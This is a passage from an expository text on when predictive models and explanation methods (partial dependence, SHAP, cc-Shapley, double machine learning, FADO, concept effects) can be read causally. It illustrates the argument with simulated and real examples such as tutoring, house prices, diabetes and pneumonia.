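The model that uses tutoring alone is the least accurate, but it gets tutoring's effect right. The lottery ensures that no arrow points into tutoring, so there are no back-door paths to block. Adding the score removes all the prediction error and reverses the sign of the model's response to tutoring.

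Adding tutoring as an input alongside the score also makes the response to the score worse, moving it from 1.5 to 2. Half of the variation in scores comes from tutoring, which the lottery made as good as random, and half comes from ability. Among students with the same tutoring, scores differ only because of ability, so one more point of score always goes with one more unit of ability, which adds another 1 to pay.

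The last two models are also perfectly accurate, and their responses are correct. But no measure of accuracy would give an analyst a reason to prefer them to the model that uses tutoring and score.

### Air pollution and house prices in Boston

Zhao and Hastie list three requirements for reading a model causally: an accurate model, enough knowledge of the causal structure to satisfy the back-door criterion, and a tool such as partial dependence to display the result. They tried this on data that David Harrison and Daniel Rubinfeld used in 1978 to estimate what people would pay for clean air. For each of 506 areas of Boston, the data include the median house price, the concentration of nitric oxides, and attributes such as crime, number of rooms and distance from the city centre.

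They trained three models to predict the price: a random forest, a gradient boosting machine, which adds many small decision trees one after another, and Bayesian additive regression trees. In all three, the partial dependence on nitric oxides suggested that pollution hardly matters until it reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where the predicted price drops. Nearly all the individual curves from the random forest dropped at the same level. These curves don't support Harrison and Rubinfeld's assumption that the value of a house changes smoothly with air quality.

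To interpret the drop as an effect of pollution, Zhao and Hastie had to assume that pollution does not affect any other input and that the other inputs block every back-door path. They say these assumptions rest on their judgement. The first is debatable, because pollution may drive richer residents away and so change the share of lower-class residents, which is one of the inputs. The second fails if the most polluted areas have some other drawback, such as noise, that is missing from the data. Agreement between the three models is not evidence against confounding, since all of them were trained on the same 506 areas and would share it. The Bayesian model's curve also behaved oddly between 0.6 and 0.7, close to the drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal.

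They also looked at distance from five employment centres. Prices are higher farther out, and they take this trend as the total effect of distance on price, since no other attribute is likely to affect an area's location. With the other inputs fixed, however, the model's predictions fall with distance, and most of the drop is very close to the centres. They conclude that people will pay more to live near a centre when two areas are otherwise alike.

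That is plausible, but the tutoring example has the same pattern, with a total effect of +1 and a response of −1 when the score is fixed. There, the true direct effect on pay is 0, and the −1 comes entirely from unobserved ability. If crime and house prices have an unobserved common cause, the reversal for distance could arise in the same way.

The order of events can make the assumptions easier to defend. Zhao and Hastie used data on about 39,800 online news articles to study whether emotional titles get more shares. Editors usually settle on the title near the end of the editorial process, so it is unlikely to affect the other inputs. The raw differences in shares were as large as 30%, but the partial dependence plots showed differences of at most 10%. They still recommend using such plots to suggest hypotheses for a careful study or an experiment, not to replace one.

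### When the fit is the problem

For the two formulas to match, f must also equal the average outcome, which no model learns exactly. Dassen's *PDP and Causal Interpretation* compares partial dependence curves with true intervention curves in simulations of five causal graphs, each with an outcome Y and two inputs, X and Z. For each graph, Dassen trained random forests at three noise levels and three sample sizes, 20 times each.

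In the three graphs that satisfied the criterion, the curves matched well except near the ends of X's range, where the forests had little data and the curves were too flat. The curves did not match in the two graphs where X affects Z. In one of them, Z := X + noise and Y := Z + X + noise, so the total effect of X is 2, but a perfect predictor's output changes by only 1 per unit of X. The forests' curves were too shallow, and the mismatch grew as the number of cases rose from 100 to 10,000 because the forests became better predictors.

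In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Buijsman argues that ordinary predictive models give biased estimates of effects because they don't model how the other inputs influence the treatment. Buijsman describes double machine learning as the remedy. One model predicts the treatment X from the other inputs C, and another predicts the outcome from C. The analyst subtracts each prediction from the real value, then regresses the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals. The slope is the estimated effect. To limit overfitting, the analyst runs the regression on cases that weren't used to train the models.

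This is good advice for finite datasets. For example, a penalty on large weights can shift part of a treatment's effect onto a correlated input with little loss of accuracy. But Buijsman overstates the problem by suggesting that the bias would remain even if the inputs included all the confounders. If C satisfies the criterion and f equals the average outcome, partial dependence gives exactly the right answer.

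Double machine learning also can't correct for a missing confounder. If the test score is the treatment and tutoring is the only other input, tutoring predicts a score of T and pay of T. Subtracting these predictions leaves A in the score and 2A in pay, so the estimated effect is 2, the same wrong value that the pay predictor gives.

### Non-zero responses and direct causes

The back-door criterion requires a separate check for each input. *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a condition that covers all inputs together. The inputs must include every direct cause of the outcome and nothing that the outcome affects. The model's response to any input then estimates that input's causal effect on the outcome with the other inputs held fixed. If any of the other inputs are mediators, this is a controlled direct effect. The model with score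 and ability meets the condition, and its rule, S + A, is the structural equation for pay. The original pay predictor does not meet it, because ability is not one of its inputs.

In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) try to determine only whether an input is a direct cause of the outcome, not how large its effect is. For an input that is 0 or 1, they define the average model intervention effect as the average change in the prediction when the input goes from 0 to 1 and the other inputs stay the same. This is the difference between the partial dependence curve's values at 1 and 0.

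Their main theorem assumes that the model gives the exact probabilities of the outcome, that there are no unobserved variables, and that the outcome affects none of the inputs. It also assumes faithfulness, meaning two variables are independent in the data, given some others, only if the causal graph implies it. They state that, under these assumptions, the average effect is non-zero if and only if the input is a direct cause of the outcome.

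The "only if" part holds without faithfulness. If there is no arrow from an input to the outcome, then the other inputs include all the direct causes, and once those are fixed the input carries no further information about the outcome. The converse does require faithfulness. Without it, a direct cause could be undetectable in the data because it raises the outcome in some cases and lowers it equally in others, depending only on background noise. Wang and colleagues explain that exact cancellation has probability zero if one draws the model's probabilities at random. Near-cancellation is much more common, though, and can look the same in a finite dataset.

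Even with faithfulness, the converse does not guarantee a nonzero average effect. The proof shows that a direct cause changes the prediction for some cases, but changes in opposite directions can average to zero. This would happen if pay followed the earlier rule that multiplies having a tutor by a motivation score with an average of 0. Tutors and pay would be associated in the data because motivated students seek out tutors, so faithfulness would hold. The average effect would still be 0, and only the individual curves would show that tutors matter.

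Real data nearly always lack some of the causes, so Cheng and colleagues extend the theorem to unobserved direct causes. An input can stand in for one by causing it (they call such an input an activator) or by being an effect of it (a proxy). Activators and proxies also have non-zero average effects, according to the extended theorem. So may some inputs that are neither these nor direct causes, in three situations:

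- The input causes a proxy.
- The input and a proxy have an unobserved common cause.
- An inducing path connects the input to the outcome. On such a path, every observed variable in between is a collider that also affects the outcome. (A relaxed version allows an exception next to the outcome.)

Tutoring shows the difference between causing a proxy and having an inducing path. Suppose first that the test score has no effect on pay, so that Y := A. The score is then just a proxy for ability. The best predictor is S − T, and its response to tutoring is −1, although tutoring has no effect on pay. Cheng and colleagues' remedy is to test whether the input and the outcome are independent. They are, so the analyst can discard tutoring. (The test can miss such an input if it is also related to the outcome in some other way.)

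In the actual example, the score does affect pay. The path tutoring → score ← ability → pay is now an inducing path, because the score is both a collider on it and a cause of pay. Tutoring has a correlation of about 0.45 with pay, so the independence test keeps it on the list of apparent direct causes, with a response of −1. Its real effect on pay is positive and runs only through the score.

Cheng and colleagues consider this situation rare. They generated sets of 100 random graphs with four unobserved variables and found between 2 and 10 inducing paths per set. But the arrows in those graphs were placed at random. In data about people, something like ability or family background often influences both a mediator and the outcome, so inducing paths may be much more common there.

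They also tested the theorems on simulated data from random graphs with 40 to 80 observed variables. The match between direct causes and non-zero effects was mostly between 93% and 99% when there were no unobserved variables, and about 84% to 99% when there were two to six unobserved variables that had activators or proxies. The printed formula for this match divides the union of the two sets by the number of direct causes, which could never give less than 100%. Presumably they meant the intersection, which gives the share of direct causes that the method found. An input with a spurious effect would not lower that share, so the figures would not show how often spurious effects occurred.

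Cheng and colleagues also tested the method with unobserved causes that had neither an activator nor a proxy. It found 80% to 86% of the direct causes when there were two such unobserved causes and 69% to 74% when there were six. They conclude that a causal reading is impossible in this situation and advise against explaining inaccurate models. This is too strict, because an unobserved cause that is independent of the inputs only adds noise, which makes weak effects harder to detect but does not bias them. For example, the model with tutoring alone leaves out ability and explains only 20% of the variance, but its response of 1 is correct.

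Cheng and colleagues' most useful result is a comparison of two models on simulated insurance data, where the direct causes of a car's repair cost were damage, theft and the car's value. A logistic regression and a random forest were both 98.6% accurate. The six largest effects in the regression were all for damage and theft, while the forest ranked two accident variables, which are only indirect causes, fourth and fifth. They suggest that experts who know some of the direct causes could use such rankings to choose between equally accurate models.

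### The causal hierarchy theorem

All these results depend on assumptions about the causal structure, and no amount of observational data can make those assumptions unnecessary. This follows from the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues. If a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that its observational data settle all questions about interventions is zero. They also show that for every structural causal model, there is another that produces the same data but gives different answers about interventions.

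To prove this, they consider two situations. If some variables are dependent, one can build a second model in which a single background factor produces all the variables and none of them affects another. If all the variables are independent, one can add an effect that doesn't show in the data. For example, suppose that two fair coins decide whether a patient gets a treatment and whether the patient recovers:

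- In one world, the first coin decides treatment and the second decides recovery. Treatment does nothing, and half of all patients recover.
- In the other world, patients get the treatment if the coins match. They recover if the first coin is heads, and treatment would also cure those with tails and then heads. But those patients' coins don't match, so they never get it.

In both worlds, half of the treated and half of the untreated patients recover. Treating everyone would leave the recovery rate at 1/2 in the first world and raise it to 3/4 in the second. Assuming faithfulness would rule out the second world, because treatment affects recovery there but is statistically independent of it.

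The tutoring data also fit a second world, one in which ability affects only the test score and pay is really

Y := 2S − T.

The lottery, the scores, everyone's pay and the best predictor are the same as before. But now the predictor is the structural equation for pay, and raising a student's score by one point raises pay by 2 instead of 1. Any table of tutoring, scores and pay from one world could equally have come from the other. Telling the worlds apart requires knowing whether tutoring or ability affects pay directly. The total effect of tutoring is 1 in both worlds, because the lottery identifies it.

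*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines a neural causal model as a structural causal model in which each equation is a neural network and the background factors are uniform random numbers. The paper proves that for any structural causal model with finitely many possible values, some neural causal model matches it exactly on associations, interventions and counterfactuals. But training a neural causal model to reproduce the observed data almost never guarantees that it predicts the effects of interventions correctly, because networks that predict different effects can fit the data equally well, and training doesn't favor the correct one. Using a more flexible network doesn't solve this, since it only increases the number of causal models that the network can fit.

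In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) reach a similar conclusion without relying on probabilities over models. They show that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only for a "meager" set of models, a topologist's term for a negligible set.

Causal inference from observational data is still possible, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress, but the analyst must add information that the data don't contain. Xia and colleagues build a known causal diagram into the network, so that it can represent only causal models consistent with the diagram. Their algorithm then checks whether all such networks that fit the data give the same effect. If they do, it returns the estimate. Otherwise, it reports that the effect is not identifiable.

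### Randomised training data

Experiments provide some of the missing information by replacing an input's usual causes with random assignment. The input then has no back-door paths to the outcome, so the raw average E[Y | X = x] equals E[Y | do(X = x)].

The tutoring lottery has this benefit only for tutoring, and only if the analyst chooses the other inputs carefully. Inputs fixed before the lottery, such as ability or an earlier test score, are safe to add and make the predictions more accurate. The later test score is not safe to add, because tutoring affects it.

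Suppose that the school also assigned test scores by lottery, with the same spread as before. Scores would then be unrelated to ability, and the best predictor of pay from tutoring and score would be f = S. It would explain 67% of the variance in pay, down from 100%, but its responses would now equal the direct effects on pay, which are 1 for the score and 0 for tutoring, since tutoring affects pay only through the score. The data would no longer show the total effect of tutoring, because under the second lottery tutoring would not affect the score.

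When a lottery assigns every input, E[Y | x] equals E[Y | do(x)] for all the inputs together. If a model learns this average, changing any input while holding the others fixed changes its prediction by the average effect of that change on the real outcome. This result applies only to the conditions of the experiment. For example, if pay depends on rank, a lottery that gives extra tutoring to a few students measures how much tutoring raises their pay when most others don't have it. Giving it to everyone may raise pay much less.

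## How accurate predictors mislead about causes

In most training data, the inputs were not assigned at random. Companies offer discounts to the customers they fear losing, and doctors give the most care to the patients who look sickest. A model trained on such data can predict very well even if the way its predictions change with an input has little to do with that input's effect on the outcome. Several research groups have simulated data with known effects to see how this happens and to test possible fixes.

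### Breakfast and diabetes

In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe imagine a patient who has a blood test for diabetes but ignores the instruction to skip breakfast. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate eaten at breakfast in grams, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Among all patients, 15% have diabetes, and they eat the same breakfasts as everyone else. If the noise is normally distributed, the best prediction is

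P(Y = 1 | G, C) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 0.4 · (G − 0.4C − 109).

Suppose the reading is 145. After 60 g of carbohydrate, the average reading is 109 without diabetes and 149 with it, so the probability of diabetes is about 99%. After 100 g, the averages are 125 and 165. The reading is exactly halfway between them, so it gives no information about diabetes, and the probability stays at 15%.

Adding 40 g to the recorded breakfast therefore lowers the predicted risk by 84 percentage points, although eating a larger breakfast does not prevent diabetes. Both predictions are correct. A large breakfast explains the high glucose reading, so there is less reason to suspect diabetes. Glucose is a collider here because breakfast and diabetes both raise it, and holding it fixed makes the two correlate. Statisticians call this collider bias.

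An input like breakfast is called a suppressor. It has no association with the outcome by itself but improves predictions by removing noise from another input. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) gives a simpler example (XAI stands for explainable AI). One input is a signal plus a distractor, x₁ = z + η, and the other is the distractor alone, x₂ = η. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the signal exactly. In the pay predictor, 2S − T, the weight of −1 on tutoring similarly corrects for the part of the score that came from tutoring. But tutoring also raises pay, so it isn't a pure suppressor.

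Many explanation methods assign importance to suppressors. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), the scores from several gradient-based methods reduce to the model's weights when the model is linear. In the distractor example, the weights are 1 and −1, so x₂ looks as important as x₁. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested popular methods on simulated linear data and found that many performed poorly when suppressors were present.

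However, those test results depend on the benchmark's definition of importance, which counts an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. Someone who wants to know what the program uses should give x₂ credit, because the predictions get worse without it. Breakfast deserves credit for the same reason. A model that receives only the glucose reading of 145 would predict an 81% risk for both patients, which is somewhat too low for the one who ate 60 g and far too high for the one who ate 100 g.

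### Observing one input and setting the others

The simplest way to avoid collider bias is to score each input separately by comparing E[Y | Xⱼ] with E[Y]. Breakfast then scores zero. But this method misses inputs that matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe give the example of an outcome that is the product of two independent inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and say that both inputs score zero. That is true if the inputs are coded as −1 and +1, but not if they are coded as 0 and 1, because learning that one input is 1 then raises the expected product from 1/4 to 1/2.

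Their own method, cc-Shapley ("cc" for causal context), keeps the Shapley average over all orders but changes what goes into it. For an input Xⱼ and a group K of other inputs, it averages

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(K)] − E[Y | do(K)].

The analyst observes the input that is getting the score and sets the others by hand. This matters for any path between Xⱼ and the outcome that involves another input, Xₖ:

- If Xₖ is a mediator or a common cause on the path, observing it and setting it both block the path.
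- If Xₖ is a collider on the path, or an effect of one, observing it can open the path. Setting it cannot, because the intervention removes the arrows into Xₖ, and its value then carries no information about its usual causes.

Since an intervention on the other inputs never opens a closed path, an input with no open path to the outcome always scores zero.

The patient who ate 100 g and had a reading of 145 has a predicted risk of 15%, the same as the average, so there is no gap to explain. Conditional Shapley values nevertheless give glucose +33 percentage points and breakfast −33. The cc-Shapley values are +33 for glucose and 0 for breakfast. These don't add up to the gap, because Martin and Haufe knowingly give up that property.

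A cc-Shapley value is not a causal effect either. Glucose gets a high score because it is a symptom of diabetes, but lowering a patient's glucose would not remove the disease. The do-Shapley values, which measure effects on the real outcome, are zero for both inputs. The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues measure effects on the program's output, so a large breakfast still gets a negative score for diabetes.

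In another simulation, Martin and Haufe made a high body mass index (BMI) a cause of diabetes, with a risk of about 12% at a BMI of 25 and 18% at 30. The model also received two blood sugar measurements, which a high BMI and diabetes each raise. Conventional Shapley values made a high BMI appear to lower the risk, because a given blood sugar reading is weaker evidence of diabetes in a heavy patient than in a thin one. The cc-Shapley values correctly showed that a high BMI raises the risk.

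They also generated 3,000 random linear causal models with eight inputs and looked at how the weight of one input changed when they took a second into account. When the second input was mainly a collider, observing it often moved the weight far from its value when the first input was used alone, while setting it left the weight almost unchanged. They used the LiNGAM method to infer the causal graph from the data, which is possible for linear models whose noise isn't normally distributed.

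The evidence from real data is weaker. Martin and Haufe predicted the level of the protein PKA in human cells from seven other proteins. One of these, PKC, has a slight positive association with PKA. The cc-Shapley values preserved this association, while the conventional values partly reversed it. But nobody knows the correct scores for these data, and the calculation relied on a published causal graph and on equations fitted to it. The method also assumes there are no unobserved common causes. It becomes slow as inputs are added because it requires fitting models for every group of inputs.

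### Why customers who report bugs renew

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated a company that wants to predict which customers will renew a subscription. They generated 10,000 customers and trained a model with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They gave the model eight inputs but left out how much each customer needed the product and how many bugs the customer ran into.

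The three inputs with the highest SHAP importance were the discount, advertising spending and the number of bugs the customer had reported. All three pointed the wrong way or suggested an effect that did not exist:

| Input | Apparent effect on renewal | True effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bugs reported | Positive | None |
| Discount | Negative | Slightly positive |
| Advertising | Positive | None |

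Need for the product explains the first two results. Customers who need it use it more, run into more bugs and report a larger share of them, and they are more likely to renew. The sales force gives the biggest discounts to customers who seem least interested. In the simulation's equations, one more unit of need (about one standard deviation) directly adds 1.26 to the log-odds of renewal. Raising the discount from zero to 50% adds only 0.175, so the difference in need easily hides the benefit of the discount.

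Advertising spending misleads for a different reason, since all of its confounders are among the model's inputs. The company spends more on customers who use the product often or have recently had an upgrade, and both raise the chance of renewal. Advertising spending therefore summarises two useful inputs in one number. XGBoost favours simple models, so it relies partly on this number instead of the real causes.

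The model did get the effect of the regional economy right. In the simulation, the economy is independent of all the other inputs and of the customer's need, so nothing confounds its effect.

### Where double machine learning helps

Double machine learning, which Buijsman recommends, predicts both the treatment and the outcome from the other inputs and then compares the variation those predictions leave unexplained. Dillon and colleagues applied it to advertising and found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85), which is the right conclusion. But a high p-value alone would not prove that the effect is zero. Usage and upgrades determine advertising spending almost completely in this simulation, which leaves little variation in spending from which to estimate an effect.

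Double machine learning failed for the discount. It estimated a large negative effect even after adjusting for all seven other inputs, because none of them fully captures the customer's need.

Adjusting for too many variables can also bias the estimate of a causal effect. A sales call affects renewal directly and by increasing the customer's other interactions with the company. When a model receives both calls and interactions as inputs, it attributes much of the calls' effect to the interactions, so the effect of calls looks too small. Double machine learning also underestimates the effect if the analyst adjusts for interactions. A model that received only sales calls came closer to the true effect.

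Dillon and colleagues suggest that an analyst who is unsure whether to adjust for an input should usually do so. They reason that unnecessary adjustment tends to hide or split effects, whereas missing a confounder tends to produce effects that don't exist. But adjusting for a collider also produces effects that don't exist, as in the breakfast example. In the tutoring example, double machine learning controlling for the test score estimates that one more unit of tutoring changes pay by −1. Without that control, it would give the correct answer, +1.

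When an important confounder is missing, Dillon and colleagues recommend an experiment or some other source of randomness. A company that can't assign a treatment at random might e-mail randomly chosen customers to encourage them to try it. The e-mail is then an instrumental variable. The tutoring lottery is an instrumental variable for the test score, so it can identify the score's effect on pay when the equations are linear.

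### Learning effects from simulated worlds

Double machine learning requires the analyst to pick a treatment and decide what to adjust for. Flaxman and colleagues proposed a method called FADO that estimates the effects of all the inputs at once and doesn't ask for a causal graph. For each input, it estimates

E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)],

divided by the standard deviation of Y. The inputs are standardised, so the intervention moves each one from one standard deviation below its average to one above.

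FADO is a neural network trained on simulated data. At each training step, a program draws random causal models from 11 families, including linear models, models with curved relationships and models with hidden confounders. For each model, it generates a table of 512 cases and calculates the true effects from the equations. The network receives only the table and learns to predict the effects. After 150,000 steps, which took about 15 hours on one graphics processor, it can estimate effects from a new table without further training.

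This can work because a table sometimes contains clues about the direction of cause and effect. If X causes Y in a linear model with noise that isn't normally distributed, the errors from predicting Y from X are independent of X, but the errors from predicting X from Y depend on Y. This difference disappears if X and the noise are both normally distributed.

Flaxman and colleagues tested the network on five small causal patterns, which they call motifs, with 50 versions of each. The averages were:

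| Motif | Input | True effect | FADO | SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct cause, X → Y | X | 1.33 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Observed confounder, X ← Z → Y | X | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Mediator, X → M → Y | X | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Mediator, X → M → Y | M | 1.58 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Effect of the outcome, Y → X | X | 0 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Collider, X → C ← Y | C | 0 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

SHAP scores and true effects measure different things, so their sizes aren't comparable. But the SHAP scores are large for two inputs with no effect on the outcome and close to zero for one with a substantial effect. FADO separates causes from non-causes in every row, although it underestimates the real effects by 30% to 50%.

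The researchers also generated 500 new causal models for each of several kinds of data and measured how well each method's scores correlated with the true effects. A perfect score is 1. These results are for models with five inputs:

| Simulated data | FADO | LiNGAM | Double machine learning | SHAP | Plain correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, non-normal noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
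| Linear, normal noise | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Polynomial | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Hidden confounder | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

SHAP did worse here than each input's plain correlation with the outcome. The comparison puts double machine learning at a disadvantage. The method is meant for one treatment with carefully chosen controls, but the researchers used every input as the treatment in turn. The comparison also favours FADO, which was trained on models from the same families. Do-Shapley values, calculated from the true causal model, tracked the effects better than FADO when there were hidden confounders and slightly worse when there were none.

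FADO performed much worse on a real marketing experiment in which randomly chosen customers received a promotional e-mail and the company recorded who visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column consisting of the outcome plus noise. SHAP ranked this column first, and FADO also gave it a large effect, 1.03, although changing it could not affect whether anyone visited. FADO estimated the e-mail's effect as −0.01, while the experiment showed an effect of 0.22.

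On 124 other randomised trials, FADO's estimates for the treatment had a correlation of 0.85 with the trials' own results. This is less impressive than it sounds because randomisation removes confounding, so subtracting one group's average outcome from the other's gives each trial's result exactly.

### Dependence on the simulated models

The causal hierarchy theorem applies to FADO, as it does to any method that uses only observational data. Several causal models with different effects can produce the same table. FADO is trained to minimise squared error, so the ideal network would return the average of these models' effects, weighted by how plausible each model is given the table and how often such models appear in the simulations.

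For example, suppose X and Y are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6. The effect as FADO defines it is 1.2 if X causes Y and 0 if Y causes X. When the two structures are equally common in the simulations, the best estimate is 0.6, which is wrong in both cases, and more data cannot improve it. If X caused Y in 90% of the simulated models, the best estimate for the same table would be 1.08.

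FADO therefore still relies on causal assumptions, but they are in the simulator, where users may not notice them. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend the method for ranking inputs, not for estimating effect sizes. Even the rankings require caution, given the result for the added column in the marketing data.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known misleading predictor comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one program learned a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death, although doctors consider asthma a serious danger for these patients. Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, but the team decided not to use them because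 nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind they had learned.

The usual explanation is that asthmatic patients went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they did better than other patients. Zhao and Hastie describe this as an existing policy. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports only that the doctors thought this had "probably" happened. The doctors also suggested that asthmatics notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner. Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on the doctors' judgement, not on a comparison of treatments.

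If the explanation is right, the pattern doesn't require a confounder. Treatment is a mediator, and asthma really does lower the risk of death under the hospital's current practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of asthmatic patients would die at home, 5% die in intensive care, and the hospital sends all of them to intensive care. A model that predicts a 5% risk is then correct for past patients, but if the hospital sends asthmatics home because of this prediction, four times as many will die.

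*The risks of risk assessment* (2024) describes such predictions as risks "under current care" and warns that a low risk of this kind doesn't show that a patient could safely receive less treatment.

Adding treatment as an input is not enough to solve the problem. In the invented example, no asthmatic patient stayed at home, so a model cannot learn the 20% from the data. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) reports simulations in which models given treatment as an input still underestimated the risk of treated people, severely so when the treatment was very effective.

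Caruana and colleagues suggest using a model that people can read and edit. Their model adds up one curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. They trained it on 9,847 of the pneumonia patients, and on another 4,352 it was slightly more accurate than a random forest. It learned the same asthma pattern, and it also associated chest pain and chronic lung disease with lower risk, perhaps for similar reasons. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. But deleting it treats asthma as harmless, and an expert who redraws it can't tell from the data how much higher the risk should be.

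### Whether the model is at fault

Caruana argues that whether the asthma pattern is right or wrong depends on how the model is used. An insurer forecasting deaths under current care should use the pattern because it makes the forecasts more accurate, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should not. Dillon and colleagues make the same distinction for subscriptions. Customers who report bugs tend to renew, so a finance department can use bug reports to forecast revenue, but the company should not add bugs to try to increase renewals.

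On this view, the mistake is in how people read the model, and some applied researchers now warn against it. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, which predicts live births after fertility treatment, says that the high SHAP importance of embryo quality is not evidence that changing embryo quality would change the chance of a birth. The authors use the SHAP scores to decide which data clinics should collect, and that decision requires only prediction.

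The argument works for someone who only wants a forecast and leaves everything else alone, but it is less convincing once people act on the predictions. The subscription model is accurate only as long as the sales force keeps giving its largest discounts to the least interested customers. If the company sees the negative pattern and stops offering discounts, the lack of a discount may no longer mean that a customer is keen, and the forecasts will be wrong even for the finance department.

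## Effects of concepts in images and text, and of social categories

Many models read photographs or documents, and people ask how they respond to things that, unlike tutoring in a student's file, have no entry of their own to change, such as the colour of a bird's wing, the sentiment of a review or the race of a job applicant. Changing a single pixel or word is easy, but the effect is rarely of interest. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, point out that changing one background pixel makes no difference to a model, while putting the same subject against a different background can change the label it predicts.

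### Concepts as causes of an image

In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019), Goyal, Feder and colleagues treat such concepts as causes of the image. Their structural model has two equations:

(C₀, C₁, …, C_k) := h(ε_C)

I := g(C₀, C₁, …, C_k, ε_I)

The first produces the concepts in a scene, which may be correlated, and the second turns them into an image I. A classifier f then receives the image. If C₀ is 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, its causal concept effect is

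CaCE(C₀) = E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)].

The intervention changes one concept, holds the others fixed and generates a new image through the process g, so the effect depends on g. For example, pasting a car into a street photograph may have a different effect from parking a real car in the street, which would add a shadow and reflections. The definition also assumes that one concept can change without the others, which is false when two concepts exclude each other, like day and night.

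Holding the other inputs fixed rules out confounding when the inputs are recorded. An analyst who works with a list of concepts can't rule it out this way, because the list may leave out something that affects the image. For example, if cars and bicycles often appear together, a classifier that recognises bicycles without using the cars will still give higher bicycle scores, on average, to photographs with cars in them.

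The same thing can happen with the pay predictor. Suppose ability also makes students more confident, so that confidence is A plus independent noise with variance 1. The model receives only tutoring and test score, and its prediction is T + 2A. Students with one more unit of confidence have predictions that are 1 higher on average, although making a student more confident would not change the prediction. Adjusting for the test score alone reduces the slope to 1/3. Holding both inputs fixed would give the correct effect, 0, but this doesn't work for a photograph, because fixing every pixel also fixes whether it shows a car.

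### Generating the missing image

If adjustment won't work, an analyst can try to produce the image that the intervention would have produced. Goyal and colleagues began with drawings of a single bar, which a classifier had to label as horizontal or vertical. The concept was the bar's colour, which they could change exactly. When 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red, recolouring had no effect on the predictions, although the average prediction differed by 0.21 between the colours. When the shares were 99% and 1%, the classifier did rely on colour, with a true effect of 0.58 and a raw difference of 1.00.

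Nobody can recolour a real scene this cleanly, so the researchers trained a generative model that draws an image from a class label, a concept label and some random numbers. Changing only the concept label gives a pair of images to compare. This method estimated effects of 0.02 and 0.59 for the two sets of bars. It also came close for photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in, estimating an effect of 0.65 when the true effect was 0.69. A variant that started from a given image and generated its counterpart estimated these larger effects at only about half their size.

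These cases are easy because one concept varies in a controlled way. A generator trained on ordinary street scenes may have learned that bicycles appear with cars, and may add a car when a bicycle is requested. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this. They had no true effect to compare with for hair colour in photographs of celebrities, so they used another generator's images as the standard, and the two generators could share the same faults.

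### A causal graph with missing concepts

Sani and colleagues don't generate any images. Their method looks for the causes of a prediction among concepts that people have labelled, and it allows for concepts that nobody thought to label:

1. Experts label each image with concepts that people understand, such as "curved beak" or "fluid around the lung".
2. The analyst runs the model on every image and records the prediction. This requires no access to the model's inner workings.
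3. A causal discovery program called FCI receives the table of concepts and predictions, along with one fact, that a prediction cannot cause anything in the image. FCI starts with a line between every two variables and removes the line if they are independent once some of the others are held fixed. It then works out the arrowheads from the pattern of independences. Unlike the PC algorithm, it allows for hidden common causes.
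4. The analyst reads off how each concept is connected to the prediction, Ŷ.

| Edge | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Concept → Ŷ | The concept is a cause of the prediction |
| Concept ↔ Ŷ | A hidden common cause connects them, and the concept is not a cause |
| Concept o→ Ŷ | The concept may be a cause, but a hidden common cause could also explain the association |

The researchers tested this on simulated images of bars, circles and triangles. Circles appeared at random, and horizontal bars and circles each made triangles more likely. The classifier they built was right 78% of the time, and its output depended only on the vertical and horizontal bars. They then left the horizontal bars out of the table, which made those bars a hidden common cause of the triangles and the predictions. FCI correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the predictions and triangles as a non-cause.

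FCI could rule out the triangles as a cause of the predictions because circles make triangles more likely but have no association with the predictions. If triangles affected the predictions, circles would be associated with the predictions too, unless two effects happened to cancel exactly. In the tutoring example, a lottery for public-speaking courses could help rule out confidence in the same way. If the courses make students more confident and their predicted pay stays the same, confidence is not a cause of the prediction. Without a variable like the circles or the lottery, FCI often can't determine whether a concept is a cause.

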